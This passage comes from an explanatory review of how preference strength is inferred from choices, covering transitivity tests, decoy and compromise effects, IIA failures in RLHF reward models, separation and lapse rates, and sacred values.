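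Si turned this observation into a test. She asks whether the pooled percentages could be a weighted average over people who each satisfy strong transitivity, with any number of types and any tastes. For three options the answer depends on one sum:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Anyone with a consistent ranking makes at least one and at most two of these three choices, so the three choice probabilities for a group of such people add up to between 1 and 2. The sum also stays within these limits for people who choose noisily but satisfy strong transitivity. The snack percentages (84% for KitKat over M&M's, 58% for M&M's over fruit snacks and 39% for fruit snacks over KitKat) add up to 1.81, which is within the limits. If A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% and A beat C only 60%, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and differing tastes alone could not explain it.

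Si applied the test to two existing experiments. In Clithero's, 31 people each chose once from every possible pair of 17 snacks. In the other, by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original. That experiment used 40 originals and collected 40 answers for each of 4,800 comparisons.

| Share of triples that violate each condition | Snacks (680 triples) | Images (22,400 triples) |
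|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| Moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| Weak transitivity | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Strong transitivity for each person, with differing tastes | 0% | 0.1% |

With five options per set, 99% of the snack sets and 93% of the image sets violate strong transitivity. Allowing for differing tastes reduces these figures to 0% and 0.7%. Si checked whether the remaining image violations could be sampling error by finding them in half of the data and testing them on the other half. Only one triple failed at the 5% significance level.

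A flexible enough theory fits anything, so Si compared how much random data each explanation would fit. For three options, differing tastes fit 67% of all possible combinations of percentages, and the model equivalent to weak transitivity fits 75%. For five options, the figures are 4.8% and 11.7%. Si concludes that differing tastes explain the data better than difficulty of comparison, because they fit more of the real data and less of the random data. That argument works against the weak version of the difficulty model. The moderate version fits the experiments less well, but it is also easier to refute, because it fits only 50% of random data for three options and 0.5% for five. The 41.8% for snacks is probably inflated too, because with 31 people a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about nine points, enough to produce many apparent violations even if everyone shared one scale.

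Another part of Clithero's experiment gives better evidence that tastes differ. The same people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. When the snacks were fruit snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 people never changed their answer in either comparison. Nine of these 26 always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences.

Si shows that, for up to six options, perfectly consistent people with differing tastes can produce any pattern of pairwise percentages that noisy people with differing tastes can. Pooled data on six options that pass her test could therefore come from a population in which nobody ever wavers. In that case, the percentages would show how many people prefer one option to the other, but not how strongly they prefer it.

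Her inequality doesn't rule out differing tastes for the rectangles or the lotteries either, since all three sums lie between 1.6 and 1.8. But the experiments' designs make fixed differences between people less plausible. The rectangle question has a right answer, and the lottery researchers adjusted the options until each student was roughly indifferent, so the 50% didn't come from combining students with opposite preferences. One person's tastes may still change from trial to trial. Perhaps the child badly wants a bicycle on half of all days and a pony on the rest. The child would then choose each one 50% of the time despite having a strong preference every day.

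### Cycles within one person

If someone truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utilities, even ordinal ones, can represent those preferences. Researchers have debated since the 1950s whether anyone has such preferences.

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five lotteries, each with a slightly better chance of winning than the last but a slightly smaller prize. He expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to switch to the better chance when the difference was large. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, describe how Tversky pretested 18 students and selected eight who behaved this way. They then chose between each pair of lotteries 20 times over five weeks. Tversky concluded that five of the eight violated weak transitivity.

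Later analyses of the same eight students' choices reached different conclusions. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test, and only one violation remained significant after they corrected it. More accurate methods later yielded three significant violations. In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober used Bayesian methods and found strong evidence against weak transitivity for six of the students.

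Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to the condition itself in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. Over many weeks she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her choice probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are transitive on every day.

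Another adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce these choices, even though he looks more consistent. If his rankings matched the first two percentages, both preferences would hold on at least 80% of days, so he would pick the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

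This is the inequality from Si's test, applied to one person's changing states instead of to different people. Regenwetter and colleagues used it to reanalyze Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. They found violations about as often as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce, so they concluded that preferences appear generally transitive.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) replies that neither condition is a reliable test. The second adviser's percentages could come from one fixed, transitive ranking if he makes mistakes in 10% of the first two choices and 30% of the third. Conversely, percentages can satisfy both weak transitivity and the inequality even when two-thirds of the underlying patterns are cycles. This happens if a person follows a preference cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third and a transitive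 ranking the rest, because the two cycles largely cancel out.

Birnbaum's *true-and-error model* uses repeated questions to separate mistakes from changes of mind. It treats any reversal within a short session as a mistake and allows true preferences to change only between sessions. If the chance of a mistake is *e*, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so reversals in 18% of repeated questions imply a 10% error rate. The model then estimates how often each complete pattern of preferences occurs, which can't be determined from choice percentages alone.

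In Birnbaum's experiment, 22 people answered each question twice in each of 30 sessions. The gambles, designed by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, each had three equally likely prizes, such as (15, 15, 3), (10, 10, 10) and (27, 5, 5). The first gamble beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 5/9, so anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to win will choose in a cycle. Most participants were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences changed during the study.

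Response times can also help identify cycles. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) assume that a person decides faster when the momentary preference is stronger. They infer a preference for *x* over *y* only if, for every time limit, the person picked *x* within that limit at least as often as *y*. The consistent adviser shows why this rule excludes mere changes of mind. She usually prefers the alumni center to the library by one place in her ranking, but on other days she prefers the library by two. Her library choices should be the fastest, so under this rule we cannot infer that she prefers the alumni center, even though she chooses it more often.

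They applied the rule to two earlier lottery experiments, one with 60 people and 48 repetitions of each choice, the other with 30 people and 20 repetitions. The rule revealed every preference in about 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these cycles, an average of 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were intransitive. The rule left the other possible cycles undecided. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues hold that no model with transitive preferences can explain the intransitive cycles they found, whatever the noise. However, their theorem concerns exact distributions of response times, and 20 repetitions give only a rough estimate of these.

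The evidence suggests that some preferences are intransitive, but it doesn't show how common they are in everyday choices, because all these experiments used options chosen to provoke them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a common pattern in which people repeatedly accept slightly smaller prizes for slightly better chances of winning, then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returns them to the gamble they started with. This is the reverse of Tversky's cycle. An analyst could still give each pair in such a cycle its own strength of preference, but these strengths would not be differences between utilities, so there would be no utility differences to add up across people.

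### Language models' own choices

Researchers have also fitted single utility scales to language models' choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether such a scale exists for seven downloadable models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

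For each set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choice percentages fell short of strong transitivity. They simulated the shortfall that sampling error would produce if a single scale were correct, without assuming a particular link function. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all combinations of model and task. It remained when they analyzed each version of the instructions and each order separately, so the wording of the prompts doesn't explain it. In the driverless-car task, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

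As Chawla and colleagues write, these results rule out every random utility model, but only under their definition, which requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed. Their own alternative is a random utility model in the usual, broader sense, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales in which each answer either follows one scale drawn at random or, sometimes, is a coin toss. In most cases the mixture predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains for half-lives and driverless cars.

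The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. Google's Gemma 4 31B clearly violated strong transitivity in the driverless-car task, yet the fitted mixture put all its weight on one scale. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that, without further modeling, they can't distinguish several scales from one scale with correlated noise, the same ambiguity as with the child's bicycles.

A model's answers can also fit several scales without reflecting several sets of values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main scale ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population, but two others, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third, nearly level with New York. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items. A single scale fitted to those answers would make Denver look close to many cities, although most of those comparisons are lopsided on each of the underlying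 scales.

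## Effects of the other options on inferred strength of preference

The choices discussed so far have been between two options. Shops and surveys usually offer more, and so do some of the tasks AI developers give annotators. To infer utility differences from such choices, an analyst has to assume something about how the other options affect the odds of choosing one option over another.

### Luce's rule for larger menus

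Luce's rule applies to any *menu*, the set of options on offer. A person picks A from menu M with probability

P(A from M) = *v*(A) / (sum of the weights *v* of all the options in M)

The probability of picking B has the same denominator, so the odds of A over B are *v*(A)/*v*(B) whatever else is on the menu. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). (Arrow's theorem about group rankings includes a different condition with the same name.) Conversely, if IIA holds and no probability is zero, the choice probabilities from the largest menu can serve as the weights *v*. They determine the probabilities on every smaller menu, because the ratios stay the same and the total must be 1.

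Ana picks the park over the library 70% of the time and the library over the pool 80% of the time. When all three are offered, Luce's rule predicts that she picks the park 65% of the time, the library 28% and the pool 7%. The odds of park over library are still 7 to 3, so the log-odds are 0.847 with or without the pool. If independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails, the inferred utility difference between the park and the library depends on whether the pool is offered.

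### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The log-odds are 0, so the car and the bus have equal utility. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route and timetable. Although Luce's rule predicts one-third for each option, she will probably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Her odds of choosing the car over the red bus would then be 2 to 1, and the log-odds formula would give the car an advantage of 0.69. With buses in five colors, she would take each one 10% of the time and the car's advantage would be 1.61, although neither the car nor the red bus has changed. Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using recordings of classical music instead of vehicles.

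In 1972 Amos Tversky proposed a general version, the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes a larger fraction of the choices from options that resemble it than from those that don't. He explained it by *elimination by aspects*. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. On every feature except color, the chooser keeps or discards the two buses together, and color matters only for choosing between them.

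*The quirks of human decisions* (Exploring Economics) describes Tversky's test of Luce's rule, in which people judged numbers of dots, chose between gambles and picked the most promising college applicant. The rule worked well for the dots, a simple visual task, but failed in the direction Tversky expected for the two more complex tasks. This suggests that IIA is safest to assume when people judge options on a single dimension.

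### Decoys and compromises

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the *attraction effect*. They offered two options, such as a restaurant with better food and one with a shorter drive, and added a decoy that was clearly inferior to one of them, the target, but not to the other. The decoy increased the target's share of choices.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, used the same design with televisions. Some of their 240 respondents chose between a $503 set with a picture-quality rating of 8.0 and a $350 set rated 5.5, and 33% took the cheaper one. The others chose from the same two sets plus a decoy, a $339 set rated 3.5, and 57% took the $350 set. Choices from the pair imply a preference for the $503 set of 0.71 on the log-odds scale, while choices from the larger menu imply a preference for the $350 set of at least 0.28. Respondents were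 randomly assigned to the menus, so differences in taste between the groups are unlikely to explain the reversal.

This result is harder to explain than the similarity effect. In a random utility model, the menu doesn't alter the utilities, including their random parts. Anyone who would pick the $350 set from three televisions would therefore also pick it from two, so adding an option can never increase another's share. Neither correlated noise nor a mixture of people with different tastes can explain a rise from 33% to 57%.

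People tend to choose an option more often when it lies between the others, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 as the *compromise effect*. In a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people split evenly between two Minolta cameras priced at $170 and $240. When a second group could also choose a better camera at $470, 57% took the $240 one and 22% took the $170 one. The inferred difference between the two cheaper cameras went from 0 to 0.95. A common explanation is that people weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages of the same size. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either of the others, while the cheapest and most expensive cameras each have a large disadvantage compared with the other.

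It isn't obvious whether choices between two options or among three give the better measure of strength. Frederick and colleagues discuss two explanations of the attraction effect. One is that people contrast rates of exchange. If a car that gets 35 miles per gallon costs $10,000 more than one that gets 25, each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. If a third car gets 36 and costs another $7,000, the middle car looks like a bargain. The other explanation is that the decoy widens the range. Next to a television rated 3.5, the gap between 5.5 and 8.0 seems smaller. Someone who doesn't know what a rating of 5.5 means might learn something from the decoy, so their choice among three would be better informed. If the decoy only makes the target look good, the choice between two is the better guide. The choice shares are consistent with both possibilities.

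### How robust is the attraction effect?

Frederick and colleagues doubt that the attraction effect matters much outside the laboratory. In their 38 studies, they found it in four of five cases that described options only by numbers, and in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers. They found it in none of the 27 cases where people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute.

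The best evidence comes from experiments that changed only how the options were presented. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Adding a decoy slightly worse than the riskier gamble raised that gamble's share from 14% to 28% when the chances appeared as numbers. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, its share rose only from 24% to 26%. Decoys sometimes seemed to make people less likely to choose the option they resembled. When diluted grape Kool-Aid was also offered, the share choosing normal grape over cherry fell from 53% to 39%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

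They also failed to replicate several well-known results. In an earlier study of 59 MBA students, adding a print-only magazine subscription at the same price as a print-and-web subscription raised the share choosing print and web from 43% to 72%. Among 256 picnickers who saw the same offers, the share fell from 26% to 23%. They also failed to replicate a result from Trueblood and colleagues (2013). *Not Just for Consumers* had reported context effects in judgments about rectangles and argued that such effects are a general feature of decision-making.

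Later work supports a narrower version of the attraction effect. Castillo replicated it in choices between gambles with real payments and stricter controls, but it was smaller than in earlier studies, and no existing explanation fully accounted for it. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, suggest that the effect depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as a magnitude, like length or brightness, rather than on whether it appears as a number. Hadar, Danziger and Hertwig, in *The Attraction Effect in Experience-based Decisions*, point out that people often choose from past experience, as when picking a grocer, whereas earlier demonstrations described or displayed the attributes.

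Decoys are therefore a greater worry when utilities are inferred from choices people make using tables of numbers, such as comparisons of insurance plans, than when people know the options firsthand. These doubts don't apply to the similarity effect, which requires only that some options are near-substitutes.

### Models that relax IIA

*Nested logit* handles similar options by sorting them into groups, or nests. Each nest has a parameter *λ* between 0 and 1, and its weight is

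(sum of *e*^(*u*/*λ*) over the options in the nest)^*λ*

People choose a nest in proportion to its weight, then an option within it in proportion to *e*^(*u*/*λ*). If the car and both buses have utility 0, the car's weight is 1 and the bus nest's weight is 2^*λ*. When *λ* = 1, the model is the same as Luce's rule, and the car gets one-third of the trips. When *λ* = 0.5, the car gets 41%, and as *λ* approaches 0, its share approaches half.

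When the menu contains only one option from each nest, the log-odds equal the utility differences, as in Luce's model. Between two options in the same nest, the log-odds equal the utility difference divided by *λ*. If *λ* = 0.5 and the commuter picks the red bus over the blue one 73% of the time, the utility difference is 0.5, whereas Luce's model would give 1. In nested logit, therefore, only choices between dissimilar options show strength directly, and the analyst has to decide in advance which options are similar.

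*Multinomial probit* extends Thurstone's model to larger menus and allows the noise in different options to be correlated. If the car and the two buses have equal mean utility and equally large noise, and the noise in the buses has a correlation of 0.8, the car gets 43% of the trips. One set of means and correlations must fit every menu, so no menu has a special status. But the number of correlations grows quickly with the number of options. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) prefer random effects, in which tastes vary across people, to both nested logit and a probit with unrestricted correlations. Each person can then satisfy IIA while the pooled shares violate it. Si notes that differing tastes can also explain some choice reversals, where the more popular of two options becomes the less popular on a larger menu.

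All these models keep each option's utility the same on every menu, so they can't reproduce the rise in the $350 television's share. Other models let the menu change the options' values. One is *divisive normalization*, an idea from neuroscience that Dean (2022) discusses in *Choice Set Effects*. In a simple version, an option's effective value is its original value divided by the sum of a constant and all the original values on the menu.

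Suppose Ana values the park at 6 and the library at 4, and the constant is 2. With only these two options on the menu, she divides each value by 12, and the difference between them is 0.167. If the town adds a stadium she values at 8, she divides by 20, and the difference shrinks to 0.1. If the noise stays the same, her log-odds also shrink by 40%, and the odds of her choosing the park over the library go from 70:30 to about 62:38. In this model, the original values are the true measure of strength, and recovering them requires knowing every option she considered. Normalization doesn't affect the ratios between differences on a single menu, because all the differences shrink by the same factor. For the same reason, this version can't explain a reversal in which of two options she prefers.

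The evidence for normalization is mixed. In 2013 Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported that a more valuable third option made choices between the other two less consistent. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues couldn't replicate this in two preregistered experiments in 2020.

### Choosing among several responses

Language models can phrase one answer in many ways, so the blue-bus problem arises easily in their training data. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three guesses at someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but models that assume IIA predict that it will.

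Suppose, as in another of their examples, that 60% of annotators want one kind of answer, say a short one, and 40% want a detailed one. Nobody cares which answer of a given kind they get. If the menu has two short answers and one detailed answer, annotators choose each short answer 30% of the time and the detailed one 40%. A reward model that follows Luce's rule then scores the detailed answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each short one, although most annotators prefer short answers.

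The table shows how the result depends on the task and the method of analysis. Annotators who rank the answers put equally good ones in random order.

| Annotators' task | Method of fitting scores | Score of a short answer minus score of the detailed one |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one short answer with the detailed one | Bradley–Terry | +0.41 |
| Pick the best of all three | Luce's rule | −0.29 |
| Pick the best of all three | Bradley–Terry, with the pick counted as a win over each other answer | −0.29 |
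| Rank all three | Luce's rule for first place, then again for second | +0.69 |
| Rank all three | Bradley–Terry on every pair in the ranking | +0.41 |

The method in the fourth row is *rank-ordered logit*. It imposes IIA, but rank-ordered probit need not, according to the documentation for the statistical software Stata. Xu and colleagues suggest that turning larger menus into pairs might give more robust results. In this example, that works for full rankings, which show how each annotator would choose between any two answers. It doesn't work for single picks, because supporters of the short answers still split their choices between the two. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers often split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

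The error can get worse as the language model improves. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reward model favors the less popular of their two kinds of answer if, in menus containing both kinds, the popular kind makes up a larger share of the answers than of the annotators' picks. Suppose the language model writes short answers 80% of the time. In menus of four that contain both kinds, about 66% of the answers are short, but annotators pick a short one only 60% of the time. The reward model therefore gives short answers the lower score, and training on these scores produces a language model that writes almost only detailed ones. Xu and colleagues call this a perverse incentive. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. The problem doesn't arise with menus of two, because a mixed menu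 of two always contains one answer of each kind.

They tested this with answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, both when the options were one answer from each model and when they were three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

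A reward model trained on 800 menus of two picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. One trained on 800 menus of four did so less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. This happens because three GPT-4 answers on the larger menu share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The published results cover only one question and use simulated annotators, so they show that the error can occur in a real reward model but not how often it does.

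### What pairwise comparisons avoid

Asking only about pairs prevents similar answers from splitting votes within a question, and Xu and colleagues accept that the usual method of training a reward model on pairwise data largely avoids the problem. Pairwise data doesn't prevent it in *inclusive learning*, which is meant to produce a language model that reflects the variety of people's preferences, and which uses the probability of each response as its score. If annotators choose a short answer over a detailed one 60% of the time, this method trains the model to make each short answer 1.5 times as probable as each detailed one. With ten possible answers of each kind, the model writes a short one 60% of the time, as intended, but with ten short answers and 100 detailed ones, it writes a short one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long responses, because there are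 more ways to phrase them.

The other responses in the data can still affect a standard reward model's scores, though more subtly. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C. A population of perfectly consistent people could produce these figures. If the data contain only A and B, the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.20 higher than B. If they contain all three pairs equally often, it scores B 0.14 higher than A, because B does so well against C. Adding a near-duplicate of C, with all pairs still compared equally often, increases B's lead to 0.33. The annotators' preferences between A and B are the same in all three cases. If the percentages fitted a single Bradley–Terry scale exactly, the extra responses would make no difference.

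Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, a rule called the Borda count. The scores therefore depend on which alternatives the data contain. Developers usually sample the alternatives from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of a few answers. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

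Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, by Ariel Procaccia and others, that gives a response less weight when there are more responses similar to it. Developers represent responses as points in a space and weight each by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. If people's preferences change smoothly across that space, adding a near-duplicate barely alters the scores. But someone still has to decide what counts as close. If C and its near-duplicate share the weight that C had alone, B's lead returns to 0.14. The weighting removes the effect of the duplicate but not of C, so A's original lead of 0.20 doesn't return.

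Another approach, the *maximal lottery*, doesn't use scores. It chooses responses at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would produce responses that people prefer more often than not. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained with RLHF almost always gave the majority's favorite of two responses, but almost always gave the other one when the data included a third response. The maximal lottery kept choosing the majority's favorite. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates don't affect such lotteries, although near-duplicates can. The lottery's probabilities determine how often to give each response, but they aren't utilities and don't measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

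## Near-certain choices and preferences that allow no trade-off

All the methods described so far infer strength of preference from occasional choices of the less preferred option. These choices become rarer as the preference gets stronger, so there is the least evidence about the strongest preferences, which matter most.

### Twenty choices out of twenty

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice probability of 99% corresponds to a utility difference of 4.6, and 99.99% to one of 9.2. As the probability approaches 100%, the difference grows without limit and becomes more sensitive to small errors in the estimated probability. Overestimating the probability by one percentage point changes the inferred difference by 0.04 if the true probability is 50%, but makes it infinite if the true probability is 99%.

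Suppose the town adds a landfill to its list, and Ana picks the park over the landfill 20 times out of 20. Someone who picks the park with probability 86% would produce such a run about one time in 20. An analyst can therefore be 95% confident that Ana's probability is at least 86%, which means a utility difference of at least 1.8. There is no upper limit, because a larger difference always fits the data better. A difference of 5 would produce an unbroken run 87% of the time, and a difference of 10 would do so 99.9% of the time. Even if Ana picked the park 200 times out of 200, the lower bound would rise only to 4.2. But if she had picked the landfill once in her 20 choices, perhaps by mistake, the best-fitting difference would be 2.9.

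Statisticians call this problem *separation*. When some set of scores puts the chosen option first in every comparison, multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 always improves the fit, so no finite scores fit best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that a model of noisy choice can fit perfectly consistent preferences by scaling up the scores. The scores then keep the right order, but their sizes come from the fitting procedure. Suppose Ana always picks the park over the library, the library over the pool and the park over the pool, and each pair comes up equally often. A program that starts with equal scores and adjusts them step by step will keep the library exactly halfway between the other two, whatever Ana's true utilities are, because nothing in the data distinguishes the gap between park and library from the gap between library and pool.

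### What sets the number instead

Analysts who need a finite number have to add an assumption. They may use a *prior*, a judgment, made before seeing the data, about which differences are plausible. A penalty on large scores has the same effect. They may also stop the fitting before the scores grow very large. The table applies common versions of these methods to Ana's 20 choices.

| Assumption | Inferred utility difference |
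|---|---|
| Count an extra half choice for each option | 3.7 |
| Normal prior centered on 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.1 |
| The same, standard deviation 3 | 3.8 |
| The same, standard deviation 10 | 5.8 |
| Gradient descent from 0 with step size 0.1, stopped after 100 steps | 2.2 |
| The same, stopped after 1,000 steps | 4.6 |
| The same, stopped after 10,000 steps | 6.9 |

None of these assumptions is unreasonable, but the answers range from 2.1 to 6.9.

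Careless answers create the opposite problem. People sometimes press the wrong button or stop paying attention, and the *lapse rate* is the share of answers they give this way. Suppose 1% of a person's answers are coin tosses. She will pick even an infinitely better option only 99.5% of the time, so the log-odds formula can never give a difference above 5.3. A true difference of 3 appears as 2.9, and a true difference of 5 appears as 4.4. Differences of 10 and 20 both appear as 5.3.

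An analyst can include lapses in the model, but the result is extremely sensitive to the assumed lapse rate. If someone picks an option 99.5% of the time, the inferred difference is 5.3 with no lapses, 6.0 with a lapse rate of 0.5%, and 6.9 with a rate of 0.8%. At 1%, it has no upper limit. Distinguishing a rate of 0.8% from one of 1% would take tens of thousands of answers to questions with an obvious right answer. The analyst would also have to assume that every wrong answer was a lapse rather than a rare but real reversal of preference.

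### Spelling slips and dangerous advice

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of language model responses. In the first pair, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would reject the worse response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

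The correct spelling decides the choice because nothing else differs, as with the bell on the child's bicycle. The medical error would decide the choice even if the dangerous response were better in several other ways, but a comparison of one pair can't show that. More answers about the same two pairs wouldn't help much either. If the reversal rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000, the inferred differences would be 6.9 and 8.5, and a slight change in the rate of lapses could reverse their order.

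Real datasets are far less precise than this because, as Whitfill and Slocum note, they typically contain a single comparison of any two responses. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Chatbot Arena ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modeling, *N* responses usually come with only *N*/2 comparisons, and every pair is unanimous because only one person has judged it. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, the fitted difference within every pair would be infinite.

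Reward models avoid this because they calculate scores from features of the text, so comparing two responses also affects the scores of others. This could help separate the spelling slip from the medical error. If annotators often prefer a helpful answer with a slip to a less helpful one without it, the model can learn that slips matter little. However, it can learn how much worse dangerous advice is only if annotators sometimes choose a response containing such advice because it is better in other ways.

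### Large, lexical and sacred preferences

Some preferences may have no finite strength to measure. Suppose someone always refuses to let loggers cut down an old forest in exchange for money. Her preference may be large but finite, so a big enough sum would change her mind. It may instead be *lexical*, meaning she compares the forest first and considers money only to break ties, just as second letters affect dictionary order only when the first letters match. Or the forest may be a *sacred value*, which she refuses to trade at all. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparisons and trade-offs with ordinary values.

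A lexical preference can be consistent, yet no single scale can represent it when both goods vary continuously. Suppose each plan leaves some area of forest standing and pays either $0 or $1, and the person considers money only when the areas are equal. For every area, the plan that pays $1 must have a higher utility than the plan that pays nothing, which leaves a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different areas can't overlap, because a plan with more forest and $0 beats a plan with less forest and $1. Every gap contains at least one fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, so each possible area would have a fraction of its own. There are too few fractions for this, because the areas form a continuum and, unlike fractions, can't all be put in a numbered list.

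If forest came only in whole acres, a numerical scale could represent a lexical preference for forest over money. The number of acres plus *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the amount of money, ranks all plans correctly because the second term never reaches 1. But this scale fails as a cardinal utility. It implies that a person would accept a one-in-a-million risk to one acre for a few dollars, whereas someone with a truly lexical preference would accept no risk at all. The method of von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore cannot measure her preference. If she can choose between the forest for certain and a gamble that yields the forest plus $100 with probability *p* and only the $100 otherwise, she rejects the gamble at every *p* below 1 and prefers it at exactly 1, so she is never indifferent. Someone with a large but finite preference would be indifferent at some probability close to 1.

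Sacred values differ from lexical preferences because they may concern actions as well as outcomes. In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe a dilemma in which opening a dam would wipe out two species of fish but save 20 others. A person who put species lexically above everything else would open the dam, but many people with *protected values* (a closely related term for values that resist trade-offs) say they would not.

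Adding money to a deal can also reduce support for it. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of proposed deals over Iran's nuclear program. People who considered the program sacred showed less support and more anger when the deal included a payment of $40 billion to Iran. With a lexical preference, extra money should either break ties in favor of the deal or make no difference, so an infinite utility for the program wouldn't explain these answers either.

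### How firm are sacred values?

Tetlock and colleagues found that people object even to comparing a sacred value with money. In their study, 228 people read about a hospital administrator's decision. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Readers' average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 1.5 if he quickly decided to save the boy, 3.4 if he saved him after long thought, and 5.7 if he chose the hospital after long thought. In another version, he had one liver and two dying boys, a conflict between sacred values that the researchers call a *tragic* trade-off. In that version, long thought reduced average outrage from 4.4 to 3.2.

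So anyone asked to put a price on a life has a reason to refuse immediately, whatever trade-offs they would make in practice. Tetlock and colleagues stress that a community's declared policy toward a sacred value is a stated preference, which its members' choices may contradict. People also differ in what they hold sacred. In another of their experiments, student political activists were much more outraged by trade in things such as votes, organs and adoption rights than by ordinary purchases, but the libertarians among them hardly minded such trade.

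*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested how absolute such refusals are. Interviewers read 13 situations to 50 students, who on average called 57% of the situations unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". 58% of the students said this about cutting down an old-growth forest, and 90% said it about a company dumping trash in a river. When asked for benefits that might justify each action, the students could think of some in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers. In later experiments, people expressed fewer protected values when the harm was smaller or less likely, as one would expect if many of these values are large but finite.

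Reframing has a larger effect. Iliev and colleagues describe an experiment by Philip Tetlock with people who firmly opposed markets in human organs. He told them that such sales would be allowed only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell them. 40% then changed their minds. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) concludes that people often accept violations of sacred values once someone presents them as routine or tragic trade-offs.

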